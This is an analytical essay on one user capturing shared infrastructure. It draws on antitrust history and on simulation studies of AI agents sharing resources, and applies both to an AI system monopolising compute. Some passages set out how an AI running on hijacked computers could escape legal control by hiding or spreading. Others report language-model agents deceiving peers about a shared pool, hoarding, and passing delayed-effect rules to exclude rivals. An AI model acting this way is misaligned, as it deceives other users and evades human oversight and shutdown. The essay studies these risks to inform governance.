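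Suppose a mill turns a load of logs into lumber worth $100 and has other costs of $10. If it pays $80 for the logs, it makes $10. A rival with other costs of $25 loses $5 on every load at that price and eventually closes, but the first mill has done nothing illegal under this test. If the first mill pays $95, it loses $5 a load, and a court would then ask whether it could recover the loss. Justice Thomas wrote that companies may have many legitimate reasons to bid high, and FindLaw's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Suits* quotes his concern that a looser rule would discourage competition.

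OpenAI's memory deals would probably fail both parts. Some AI companies do sell services for less than they cost to run, as Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok Bot. But a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI's bids for memory caused such a loss, and its known direct purchases are modest.

Recoupment looks even less likely. OpenAI would have to outlast Google, Microsoft and Amazon, then force down the prices of three makers that control about 95% of the world's supply. The makers now have the stronger position. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity to five-year agreements that require large advance payments and set minimum prices for mainstream products. In an interview summarised by Notebookcheck, the guest argued that Samsung and SK Hynix would quickly renegotiate or cut off deliveries if OpenAI tried to use its supply against Nvidia. Colville wrote in February 2026 that no competition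 authority had announced an investigation.

The test would also miss a capable AI system that got more out of each chip than anyone else. It could outbid every other user and still sell its work at a profit, so it would never make the loss that the first part of the test requires. Salop's test might catch the system if it bought more chips than it could use, but not if it found profitable work for every chip. Neither test treats exclusion by a more productive buyer as an offence. That is sensible in ordinary markets, because outbidding moves inputs to the companies that use them best.

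### How quickly high prices bring new supply

High prices caused by a dominant buyer can encourage manufacturers to produce more memory, but a new factory typically takes several years to start production. Micron doesn't expect to open its two new plants in Idaho until at least 2027, and SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late that year. Manufacturers can afford to build. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and the industry's revenue was nearly $200 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

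Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from 2028, according to Intel's chief executive, to 2030, which SK's chairman has mentioned. SK's date deserves some caution because, as a seller, it gains when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts. New data centres are also slow to arrive. The head of Vultr, a cloud company, said in the spring that all the power available through 2026 was already committed.

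High prices can also make producers reluctant to expand. Samsung had 39% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If it makes the same share of all chips, and buyers respond to price as weakly as in the earlier example, then making 1% more would raise total supply by 0.39%, lower the price by nearly 4%, and reduce Samsung's revenue by about 3%. In the short run, then, the three makers have little reason to expand quickly. But buyers respond more strongly over several years, and a maker that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why all three are building.

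Chinese makers could add supply sooner. CXMT is already the fourth-largest DRAM producer, and Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory. But the Pentagon lists CXMT as linked to China's military, and the three established makers oppose letting it in.

New factories may also help the excluded users less than their total output suggests. If Samsung puts 60% to 70% of its capacity into five-year agreements, a small company that can't pay in advance will have to compete for the remaining 30% to 40%, even after the new plants open.

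## Railway terminals and water rights: two historical cases

Memory makers can build new factories, though it takes years. Adding a crossing over the Mississippi or finding another river in a desert is much harder. At St Louis, a group of railways bought every practical route across the river, and the Supreme Court made them share it. Los Angeles bought most of the water in California's Owens Valley and kept it. A court put limits on the city only decades later, in a case about a different lake. The railways and the city both depended on other people, who could use that dependence against them, but an AI system might depend on people less.

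### How fourteen railways came to own the crossing

Twenty-four railway lines met at St Louis in the early twentieth century, and none passed through. About half stopped on the Illinois bank, across the river from the city. Bridges cost too much for each railway to build its own. Any railway could use the first one, the Eads Bridge of 1874, for the same toll, but trains could reach it only over connecting tracks owned by other companies. Justice Lurton wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) that these tracks lay "just outside the gateway, and none could enter, though the gate stood open", unless it accepted the track owners' terms.

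In 1889, the financier Jay Gould and six railways formed the Terminal Railroad Association, which took over the bridge, the main station and the connecting tracks. A second bridge, the Merchants' Bridge, opened the following year. To keep it independent, Congress had barred shareholders in any other bridge company from owning its shares. Congress later dropped the ban, and by 1893 the association controlled the second bridge too. *Terminal Railroad Revisited* (Reiffen and Kleit, 1989), a study by two Federal Trade Commission economists, quotes the government's complaint that the ban had disappeared in some "mysterious manner".

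That left the ferries. The largest ferry company, Wiggins, could carry 1,200 railway cars a day and owned several miles of the Illinois waterfront, so a new competitor would have struggled to find a landing place. In 1902, the Rock Island railway, which did not belong to the association, tried to buy Wiggins. The association bid against it, and the price rose from about $500 a share to as much as $1,500. The two sides then settled, with the association getting Wiggins and the Rock Island and seven other railways becoming members.

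The association paid an average of $782 for each of the ferry company's 9,500 shares, according to Reiffen and Kleit, although the government claimed they were worth only $300 each. It also paid $600,000 for a smaller ferry company that the government valued at $225,000. A third ferry stopped running after the association bought the railway line that brought it cars.

By the time the government sued, the association had fourteen owners. Another railway could join only if every director agreed, and each owner chose one director, so any owner could veto a newcomer. The owners had also promised to send all their traffic across the river through the association forever, and they controlled about a third of the country's railway mileage, so a rival bridge would have had few customers.

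### Who paid for the monopoly

The association charged an extra 2 cents per hundred pounds, or 40 cents a ton, on freight moving between St Louis and places up to about 100 miles away on the other side of the river. It exempted freight on longer journeys through St Louis, which could have used other bridges along the Mississippi, and trade with the southern states, which could use the bridge at Memphis.

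Shippers of local coal had no such alternative. More than 70% of the coal that St Louis used in 1907 came from within 30 miles of East St. Louis, on the Illinois bank. If the government's valuation was right, the association overpaid for the Wiggins shares by about $4.6 million. Ignoring interest, it could recover that by charging 40 cents a ton on about 11.5 million tons of freight. Some businesses moved rather than pay the charge. The president of a flour mill testified that it had a "good deal" to do with his mill's move to Alton, Illinois.

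### Why the Supreme Court ordered sharing first

The government sued in 1905 to break up the association. The railways replied that no single company could afford its own terminals, that the association paid no dividends, and that outsiders paid the same charges as owners. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that outsiders seemed to get equal treatment, but found nothing in the contracts that guaranteed it. It also pointed out that outsiders lacked an alternative only because the association had bought the other routes.

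On 22 April 1912, all eight justices who took part ruled against the railways. Joint ownership of terminals was not illegal in itself, but this arrangement broke the law because only some railways controlled facilities that all of them had to use, and the geography of St Louis left no other way into the city. It would have been legal if the association had acted as the impartial agent of every line.

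A single system saved land and track, and let a factory beside one railway send goods over another. Missouri's highest court had earlier warned that the city would be "cut to pieces" if every railway built its own tracks. So the Supreme Court tried to keep the system and change who controlled it. It gave the railways 90 days to propose new contracts that let any existing or future railway become an owner on equal terms, or use the terminals at equal cost without becoming one. The owners had to be free to use other crossings. The association had to drop its special charge on local freight unless it applied the charge equally to similar freight from farther away. The lower court would settle disputes about access.

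If the railways failed to agree on a suitable plan, the court would split the association into three competing systems, which gave them a reason to agree. In 1915, the U.S. Supreme Court changed the decree to let the association carry some local freight entirely on its own lines, and another dispute reached the justices in the 1920s.

### Did anyone lose access?

Reiffen and Kleit found no evidence for the common account of St Louis as a case of railways shutting out their competitors. They argue that the association was an ordinary monopoly that had bought its rivals and then charged customers more, and that it had no reason to exclude other railways.

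Suppose a customer will pay $10 to send a ton of freight into the city. The crossing costs its owner $1 a ton, and the owner's railway can do the rest of the journey for $6, which leaves a profit of $3. If an outside railway can do the rest for $5, the owner can charge it almost $5 for the crossing and make a profit of almost $4. Excluding the outside railway would therefore cost the owner about $1 a ton.

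On this view, the Court addressed the wrong problem. Equal access protects other railways, but a coal buyer still faces a single seller, and the association could raise other charges to make up for the local charge it lost. By 1914, only one more railway had joined. The objection is convincing about prices. But the Rock Island became a member only after an expensive takeover fight. If competitors can veto a railway's entry, a railway that can't afford such a fight is in a weak position even if they never use the veto.

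### The four-part test in MCI v. AT&T

American courts later developed the St Louis ruling into the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something its competitors can't do without. The best-known version comes from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). MCI had built microwave towers to carry long-distance calls between cities, but it needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers.

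AT&T and MCI began negotiating over a national network in September 1972 and made little progress in nine months. AT&T then filed its connection terms with 49 state regulators, so that MCI would have to fight them in each state. A court ordered AT&T to make the connections at the end of 1973. A higher court reversed that order in April 1974, and a day later AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers at 24 hours' notice. A week later, the federal regulator ordered AT&T to reconnect them. By then, MCI had postponed 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its employees. AT&T's own documents recommended "delaying tactics", which can badly hurt a new company even if it eventually wins.

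Under the Seventh Circuit's test, a plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

MCI met all four requirements. It would have needed millions of miles of cable to duplicate the local network, and AT&T showed no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing. A jury had awarded $600 million in damages, which the law tripled to $1.8 billion. The Seventh Circuit upheld the finding on local connections, rejected some of the other findings, and ordered a new trial on damages.

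Reiffen and Kleit offer a plausible explanation for why AT&T would keep competitors out when a monopolist could otherwise gain by letting them in. Price regulation keeps a monopolist from collecting its full profit at the bottleneck, so it may try to collect the rest in the market that depends on it by excluding competitors there.

*The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, a critical law-journal article, calls the test circular because a court must already believe a facility is essential before it can apply the four parts. It cites the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, who objected that the doctrine starts by assuming every business asset is open to sharing. The second part of the test does exclude most assets, since competitors can usually buy or build their own, but the word "reasonably" leaves a judge to decide how much expense is too much.

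### How Trinko narrowed the doctrine

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made the doctrine much harder to rely on. Verizon owned the established local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law required it to lease parts of that network to competitors. In 1999, competitors complained that Verizon was not filling many of their orders, and Verizon ultimately owed $13 million under settlements and orders from two regulators. A law firm that bought phone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under antitrust law.

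The Court ruled for Verizon. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had "never recognized" the essential facilities doctrine and had no need to accept or reject it now, because regulators could already force Verizon to share. He also worried that companies would invest less if they had to share the results, and that judges would have to act as "central planners" who set prices and quantities. He said the St Louis case was different because several companies had acted together, so a court only had to make them admit outsiders on the same terms. Where a single company owns the facility, a court would have to set the terms itself and supervise them.

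In another article called *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, Maurer and Scotchmer think the ruling nearly abolished the doctrine in the United States, while the European Commission successfully used it against Microsoft. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the Court for deferring too readily to monopolists.

A company that built its own data centres would look more like Verizon than like the St Louis railways. No US law requires owners of AI processors to share them the way Verizon had to share its network, so part of the Court's reasoning would not apply. But the Court's doubts about judges setting prices would apply even more strongly, because the owner could change the terms of access to a cluster every second.

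### How Los Angeles bought the Owens Valley

The Owens River carries melted snow from the Sierra Nevada through a dry valley more than 200 miles north of Los Angeles. In 1904 and 1905, Fred Eaton, a former mayor of the city, quietly bought land and water rights there. The federal government was then considering an irrigation project in the valley, and many sellers thought he was buying for the project. Los Angeles took over his purchases and finished an aqueduct in 1913.

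Most farmers in the north of the valley kept their water at first. In the 1920s, drought and rapid growth led the city to buy out farms there too, often buying some farms along an irrigation ditch but not others. Each sale affected the neighbours, because farmers along a ditch shared the cost of maintaining it.

Suppose ten farms share a ditch that costs $1,000 a year to maintain. Each farm earns $180 a year before paying its share, and the city pays nothing towards the ditch after it buys a farm.

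| Farms left on the ditch | Each farm's share of the cost | Each farm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $80 |
| 8 | $125 | $55 |
| 6 | $167 | $13 |
| 5 | $200 | −$20 |

Once the city has bought five farms and stopped paying their share of the maintenance, the other five lose money, and their owners may accept almost any offer, even if the city never threatens them. This pressure would disappear if the city kept paying. A shared computer cluster could fail in the same way if a powerful agent hired away half of its paying members and left the rest with the whole bill.

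Farmers could do much better by bargaining together. If the ditch's water is worth $5,000 a year to the city and all ten farms together earn $800, a sale creates a gain of $4,200 a year to divide. Farmers who stayed together and won half of that gain would each get $290 a year, made up of $80 to replace the farm's earnings and $210 from the gain. Farmers in the Owens Valley did form selling groups, and those downstream had another advantage because they could divert river water that the city had bought upstream.

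Some residents dynamited the aqueduct in 1924, and later that year a crowd seized one of its gates and released the water for several days. Organised resistance collapsed in 1927 when the local banks failed. Their owners, the Watterson brothers, had led the opposition to the city and went to prison for embezzlement.

By the 1930s, Los Angeles owned nearly all of the valley's farmland and most of the property in its towns. Owens Lake, at the end of the river, had dried up, and its bed became a major source of dust. Shopkeepers lost their customers but had no water rights to sell. They demanded compensation, and the city eventually bought many of them out. The Paiute people, who had irrigated the valley long before the farmers arrived, had little say in any of this.

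### Large gains and a quarrel over dividing them

In *Owens Valley Revisited* (2007), the economist Gary Libecap disputes the popular story that Los Angeles simply stole the water. He found that the transfer produced large total gains, because the water was worth far more in a growing city than on marginal farmland. Farmers who sold generally did better than if they had kept farming. He attributes the bitterness over the transfer to the division of the gains, most of which went to Los Angeles.

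The ditch example shows how both can be true. If the ten farmers sell their water for a total of $1,000 a year, each gets $100 instead of the $80 they would earn from farming. The city still keeps $4,000 of the $4,200 combined gain, or about 95%. A farmer who knows what the water is worth to the city may reasonably feel cheated.

Comparing buyers with sellers also leaves out everyone who had nothing to sell, including the shopkeepers and the people who later breathed the dust. It would leave out people in a similar position if an AI system bought processors and used them more productively than anyone else. Total output might rise, and the companies that sold the processors might do well, while people who had only rented them got nothing.

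### The Mono Lake decision

In 1941, Los Angeles began diverting four of the streams that feed Mono Lake, a salt lake north of the Owens Valley. By the early 1980s, the lake had fallen by about 45 feet and become roughly twice as salty, and coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested. The state had issued permits for the diversions in 1940, when its officials believed they had no power to refuse.

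In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court ruled that the state held Mono Lake in trust for the public. The state therefore had to consider harm to the lake when granting water rights, protect the lake where feasible, and reconsider old permits in light of new knowledge. The court did not order Los Angeles to stop taking water, and it accepted that the city's needs also counted. In 1994, the state's water board limited the diversions so that the lake could rise to a set level, which it still hadn't reached thirty years later.

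The decision shows that even a lawful owner may not keep an unlimited right to a shared resource. Such a limit can also be slow to arrive. The lake had been falling for more than forty years before the court ruled, and the ruling returned no water to the Owens Valley's farms.

### What an AI system would still need from people

The railways needed crews to run the trains, shippers to pay for them and courts to enforce their contracts. The law also recognised their bridges and shares as property, which a judge could threaten to break up. Los Angeles needed engineers, voters to approve its borrowing, and permits that the state could revise.

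An AI system acting through a company would still need somebody to lease it a data centre, a bank to hold its money, and courts to enforce its contracts. A judge could give the company 90 days to change those contracts, as the Supreme Court did with the railways. The company could also sue others, as Cloud Innovation sued AFRINIC.

An AI system might need far fewer employees, and employees can refuse orders, go on strike or tell outsiders what is happening. MCI's case was stronger because people at AT&T had written down that they were stalling. An AI system might leave more detailed records, but investigators would have to obtain them and be able to trust them.

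An AI system that controlled shared processors might also need customers less than the St Louis association did. The association wanted other railways' money, so it could gain by letting them in. An AI system that wanted the processors for its own work would have no such reason to share them, unless somebody offered more than that work was worth to it. It would still need customers or some other income to pay for electricity.

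An AI acting alone on hijacked computers would escape most legal pressure. It would have no shares for a judge to divide, no permit for the state to revise and no address where a court could send an order, although a court could still give orders to the banks and cloud companies it used. But the AI would also lose the protection of the law. The farmers who blew up the aqueduct were committing a crime, whereas the owner of a hijacked computer can legally switch it off. The AI would have to stay hidden or spread to new machines faster than people could clean the old ones.

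Some people think even a very capable AI would remain vulnerable because it would depend on power plants and chip factories that people run. This argument is strong today, when people run every stage of chip production, but it would weaken if machines took over that work. Suppose an AI holds 10% of the world's processors and can't get new ones, 5% of its chips fail each year, and everyone else's stock grows by half each year. After five years, its share would be about 1%. To maintain its share, it would need suppliers to keep cooperating.

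This dependence helps only if people know which machines to cut off and are willing to accept the disruption. The Supreme Court avoided breaking up the terminals because St Louis needed them, and California's judges didn't shut the aqueduct because millions of people drank its water. An AI system that ran hospitals' computers or managed a power grid would be physically as easy to unplug as one that mined cryptocurrency, but the people who could unplug it would have much more reason to hesitate.

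## Simulated commons: how learning agents and language models share

In a simulation, researchers can give one agent an advantage and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with a historical case like the St Louis railways. But most experiments with AI agents, like most models of shared resources, make all the agents equal and so leave out capture. In the few tests with a stronger agent, that agent sometimes kept part of the resource healthy for itself and sometimes destroyed all of it within a round or two.

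### Learning agents and the time-out beam

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), twelve agents learn to collect apples on a grid. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples remain nearby and a 1% chance if one or two remain. If none remain, nothing grows, so an area stripped bare yields no more apples until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent learns only from its own harvest. It can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, but aiming takes time and a hit earns no apples.

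Efficiency is the group's total harvest per step. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A group that harvests steadily for the whole episode scores about 500, while one that strips the map at a steady pace by step 500 scores about 250. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 when everyone harvests the same amount.

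You can't tell from the equality score whether one agent dominates. If one agent takes half the apples and the other eleven share the rest equally, the score is 7/12, or 0.58. It is also 7/12 if seven agents share all the apples equally and five get nothing.

For about the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good enough to strip the map, and their total harvest fell to less than half of what they had collected by moving at random. From about game 1,500, they learned to use the beam when apples were scarce. This always kept some agents in time-out, so fewer were picking, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents kept depleting the apples.

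In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, drove the others out and let the apples there grow back, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. It also collected more apples than they did. As in the model of four users sharing a resource, exclusion protected the part that the stronger agent held.

Agents that started equal could also become unequal. When every agent had the beam and the map had walled areas with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the harvest for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the areas were equally rich, but never did when one area was richer. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls.

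These agents had small neural networks and could not talk, bargain or make rules. The results show that trial and error can lead to exclusion, but they provide little evidence about what an agent that plans ahead would do.

### Language models sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses. Two other tasks, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic. A group survives if its resource lasts twelve months.

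Only five of the thirteen models in the main results survived any runs. GPT-4o survived most often, in 8 of 15 runs (53%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4-turbo with 6, Qwen-110B with 3 and GPT-4 with 1. Several models ruined the resource in the first month of every run.

Among the four best models, agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level, much as people did in the laboratory games that Ostrom and her colleagues ran.

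Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average and harvested 29 more units in total. But the prompt may not have improved the agents' moral reasoning, because it also gave them the sustainable amount. Without that help or any discussion, models chose a sustainable harvest at most 30% of the time.

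In a further test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and equality from 94% to 72%. In one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The newcomer was selfish but no more powerful than the others, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of unequal power.

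GovSim's main measure would also fail to detect a successful capture. Suppose one agent takes 46 tons a month and leaves the other four with 1 ton each. Together they take 50 tons, so the lake lasts all twelve months and the group gets the highest possible scores for survival and efficiency. Only the equality score would show a problem, falling to 28%.

### Newer models that write their own laws

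Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishing task with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed seven units a round. An agent that caught less had to use its savings, and dropped out for good when they ran out. In some runs, the agents could also propose laws, written as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them.

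When fish were plentiful, nobody starved over twelve rounds in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 runs with them. That difference is not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six such comparisons. The fish lasted in 72.5% of runs even without laws, which is higher than any model's rate in the original GovSim, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Scarcity was much harder for the agents. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. Four agents need exactly 28, so a group without enough savings could survive by removing one member. Only 1 of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation. Agents often proposed exiling a member, but passed only 3.4% of those proposals.

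Rehm then let one agent, the "dictator", pass laws without a vote. Every exile law now took effect, but only 6 of 40 groups avoided starvation, and the increase from 1 was not statistically significant. With a shared reserve of 100 units, 11 groups succeeded, and 10 of those kept all five members.

The dictator is a rare test of an agent that controls the rules, but Rehm measured whether the group survived, not how much the dictator took for itself. Rehm's experiment with an exile law is more relevant to capture through rules. Models voted on the same law in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. An agent that wanted to exclude a rival might therefore succeed by writing a rule that takes effect later.

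### Requests for a supply of fixed capacity

A power line or computer cluster, unlike a lake, only has a limit on how much can be used at each moment. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studied this kind of resource in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, three or four agents separately decide whether to request one unit from a supply that can serve one or two of them. They know the capacity and the number of agents, and they see how many made requests in recent rounds, but they can't communicate.

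An agent scores +1 if it makes a request and the supply can serve everyone who asked, or if it makes no request and the supply is overloaded. Otherwise it scores −1. The main comparison has four agents and a supply that can serve two. If each agent decides by flipping a coin, three or four of them make a request in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, so the supply is overloaded 31% of the time. The language models overloaded the supply more often than this, and the larger models did so most often.

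| How the four agents decide | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 31% |
| Smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku) | 54% |
| Selfish players in equilibrium | 57% |
| Larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 73% |

The row for selfish players comes from a calculation, not the experiment. An agent's instructions were to maximise its own score, and a coin flip is not the best way to do that. If at most one of the other three makes a request, it should request too. If all three do, it should stay away, and if exactly two do, it loses either way. Suppose everyone makes a request with probability p. An agent has no reason to change its behaviour when the first two cases are equally likely, which means

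(1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³.

The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which produces overload 57% of the time. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish players who can't coordinate, while the larger models did worse than both selfish players and chance.

Mori and Johnson suggest that models reason alike and so make requests at the same moments, which may be part of why OpenAI's agents overloaded their package server. But similar timing can't fully explain the result here, because the agents also made too many requests. Every overload involves at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the agents made an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round for only two places.

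Mori and Johnson's "tribes" are groups that a statistical method identified afterwards from the agents' behaviour; the agents could not recognise one another. The largest group, 48% of agents, made requests in about 85% of rounds and seldom got anything. Another 27% made requests in 59% of rounds and did best. The remaining 25% made requests in only 20% of rounds, and their longest wait without being served averaged 73.5 rounds.

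The instructions also made a large difference. They gave each agent one of six personalities, such as cautious or optimistic. When three agents shared a supply with room for one, cautious groups overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic groups in 89%.

There are good reasons to doubt that larger models are generally worse at this. Mori and Johnson warn that their runs differed in several ways, including personalities and how much randomness they added to the agents' choices. Two of their figures also conflict, so at least one is wrong unless they describe different runs. If the larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent tests of larger models belong to the middle group, whose 42 members took part in overloads in 21% of rounds on average. Even if the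 other 23 members never took part in one, the 19 could average no more than 46%.

The follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), found that overload fell almost to zero when resources were abundant. But as in the model of four users, a light load can hide exclusion. In the game with room for two, two agents could make a request every time while the other two never did. No agent could gain by changing its behavior alone, and there would be no overload or waste, but half the agents would get nothing.

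### One king among three peasants

Researchers often keep agents equal in ability on purpose. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is a GovSim study of how relationships affect cooperation. It uses the same model for every agent on a team because differences in ability might themselves lead to leadership, deference or exploitation, which are the effects a test of capture needs to detect.

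In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents more power than the others. The agents share a pool of $120. After each round, whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Three agents can each take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In a fourth version, the king tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted twelve rounds, with five runs per model in each version.

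| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. Kings who could lie announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. They usually understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less.

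Borah repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral names, in case the words "king" and "peasant" had prompted the models to act out a story. The results barely changed. People in the same role have shown more restraint than some of the models. In a one-round game that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with 19 groups, human kings took an average of $18.16. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round, while GPT-4o-mini took $72.60.

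Kings that emptied the pool earned less than they could have, and most of these models made that mistake. A player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose the three peasants take $6 each, leaving $102. A king that takes it all earns $34, and the game ends. If it takes $42 instead, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120 for the next round. The king earns $14 from what it takes and $15 from the pool, or $29 a round and $348 over twelve rounds.

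One agent's choices largely caused the collapse, though it could be mistaken for ordinary overuse. Across the eleven models, the pool tended to collapse sooner when the leader took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.86). GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, so poor arithmetic did not cause its failure.

Borah's game also can't show lasting exclusion, because to keep the pool full, the group has to leave $60 in it, which pays every agent $15 a round whatever the king does. One model played all four roles in each run, so the king's advantage came from the rules rather than greater ability.

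### What a test of capture would measure

These experiments gave one agent a beam, the last move or the power to make laws. An experiment closer to the worry about AI would pit a more capable model against weaker ones, or give one agent more turns, more money or several accounts. Perolat and colleagues ran fast players against slow ones, and large neural networks against small ones, but drew no conclusions from those runs in their discussion.

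A good test would start with five equal agents and replace one with a newcomer. It would need to vary the newcomer's strength and goals separately, because GovSim's newcomer was greedier but not stronger. The four versions would combine ordinary or greater strength with an ordinary or selfish goal. Comparing them would show whether the other agents lost access because the newcomer was greedy, because it was strong, or only when it was both. Three measurements together would distinguish overuse from domination.

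| Result | Total use | Strongest agent's share | What the others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective overuse | Above the sustainable level | About equal to the others' | Falls as the resource shrinks |
| Domination of a healthy resource | At or below the sustainable level | Far above the others' | Falls although the resource is intact |
| Domination that ruins the resource | Above the sustainable level | Far above the others' | Falls at once, then stops |

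The test should also remove the stronger agent partway through and see whether the others regain access. If they do, it had only been outcompeting them; otherwise, it may have changed the rules or left them with too few resources to return. Another version could let agents spend what they gain on more turns or a better model. None of these experiments allowed that, so they can't show whether an early lead grows by itself.

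Such a test would need many more runs than usual. If a model's true survival rate were 40%, all five runs would still fail about 8% of the time, so a score of zero out of five is weak evidence that the model always fails.

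## Rules for infrastructure when one user outweighs the rest

Researchers wrote the rules for the agents in these simulations, but fishers, farmers and herders have often written their own. Elinor Ostrom's design principles describe what the lasting arrangements have in common. Most of the principles depend on users being able to watch, punish and outvote one another, which is hard when one user is much richer or faster than the rest, or can pose as many users. Governments have other ways to limit capture of computing infrastructure, but the most powerful of these measures would give a few people or organizations control over everyone's compute.

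### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that worked everywhere and found none, so in 1990 she proposed eight broader principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked them against 77 cases, mostly of forests, fisheries, irrigation and pasture. It split three of the principles in two and recorded, for each case, which principles the users met and whether they had managed the resource successfully over the long term. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

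| Principle | Success where users met it | Success where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 79% of 39 cases | 8% of 24 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 71% of 31 | 36% of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 80% of 25 | 0% of 5 |
| 2b. Users contribute in proportion to what they get | 92% of 12 | 10% of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 74% of 27 | 27% of 22 |
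| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 76% of 42 | 14% of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 96% of 28 | 20% of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | 65% of 20 | 25% of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and nearby | 76% of 34 | 25% of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 68% of 41 | 30% of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 68% of 40 | 36% of 11 |

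The pattern is encouraging, but the cases are not a random sample, and few had information on every principle. Cause and effect may also be reversed. One study that Cox and colleagues cite found that Indian villages with forest guards had worse forests, probably because people hired guards when their forest was already in poor condition. The counts also don't separate groups of equals from groups with one dominant user, so we have to infer how dominance affects each principle.

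Clear boundaries keep non-members out, but a dominant user is often a legitimate member, as Cloud Innovation was at AFRINIC. Boundaries also fail if one agent can join many times under different names.

Rules that suit local conditions can protect weaker users if they guarantee everyone a minimum. According to Cox and colleagues, farmers in the old irrigation communities of New Mexico get water in proportion to their land when water is plentiful, but in a drought each gets enough to survive. Suppose one farmer owns 90% of the land and nine others share the rest equally. In a normal year with 100 units of water, each small farmer gets about 1.1. If a drought cuts the supply to 20, a proportional rule leaves each of them about 0.2. A guaranteed minimum of 1 unit each gives the nine small farmers 9 units and the large one 11. A computer cluster could likewise guarantee each user a minimum amount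 of processor time.

Requiring users to contribute in proportion to their use also works when one user is rich, since that user can afford to pay for what it takes. But everyone else may come to depend on its payments.

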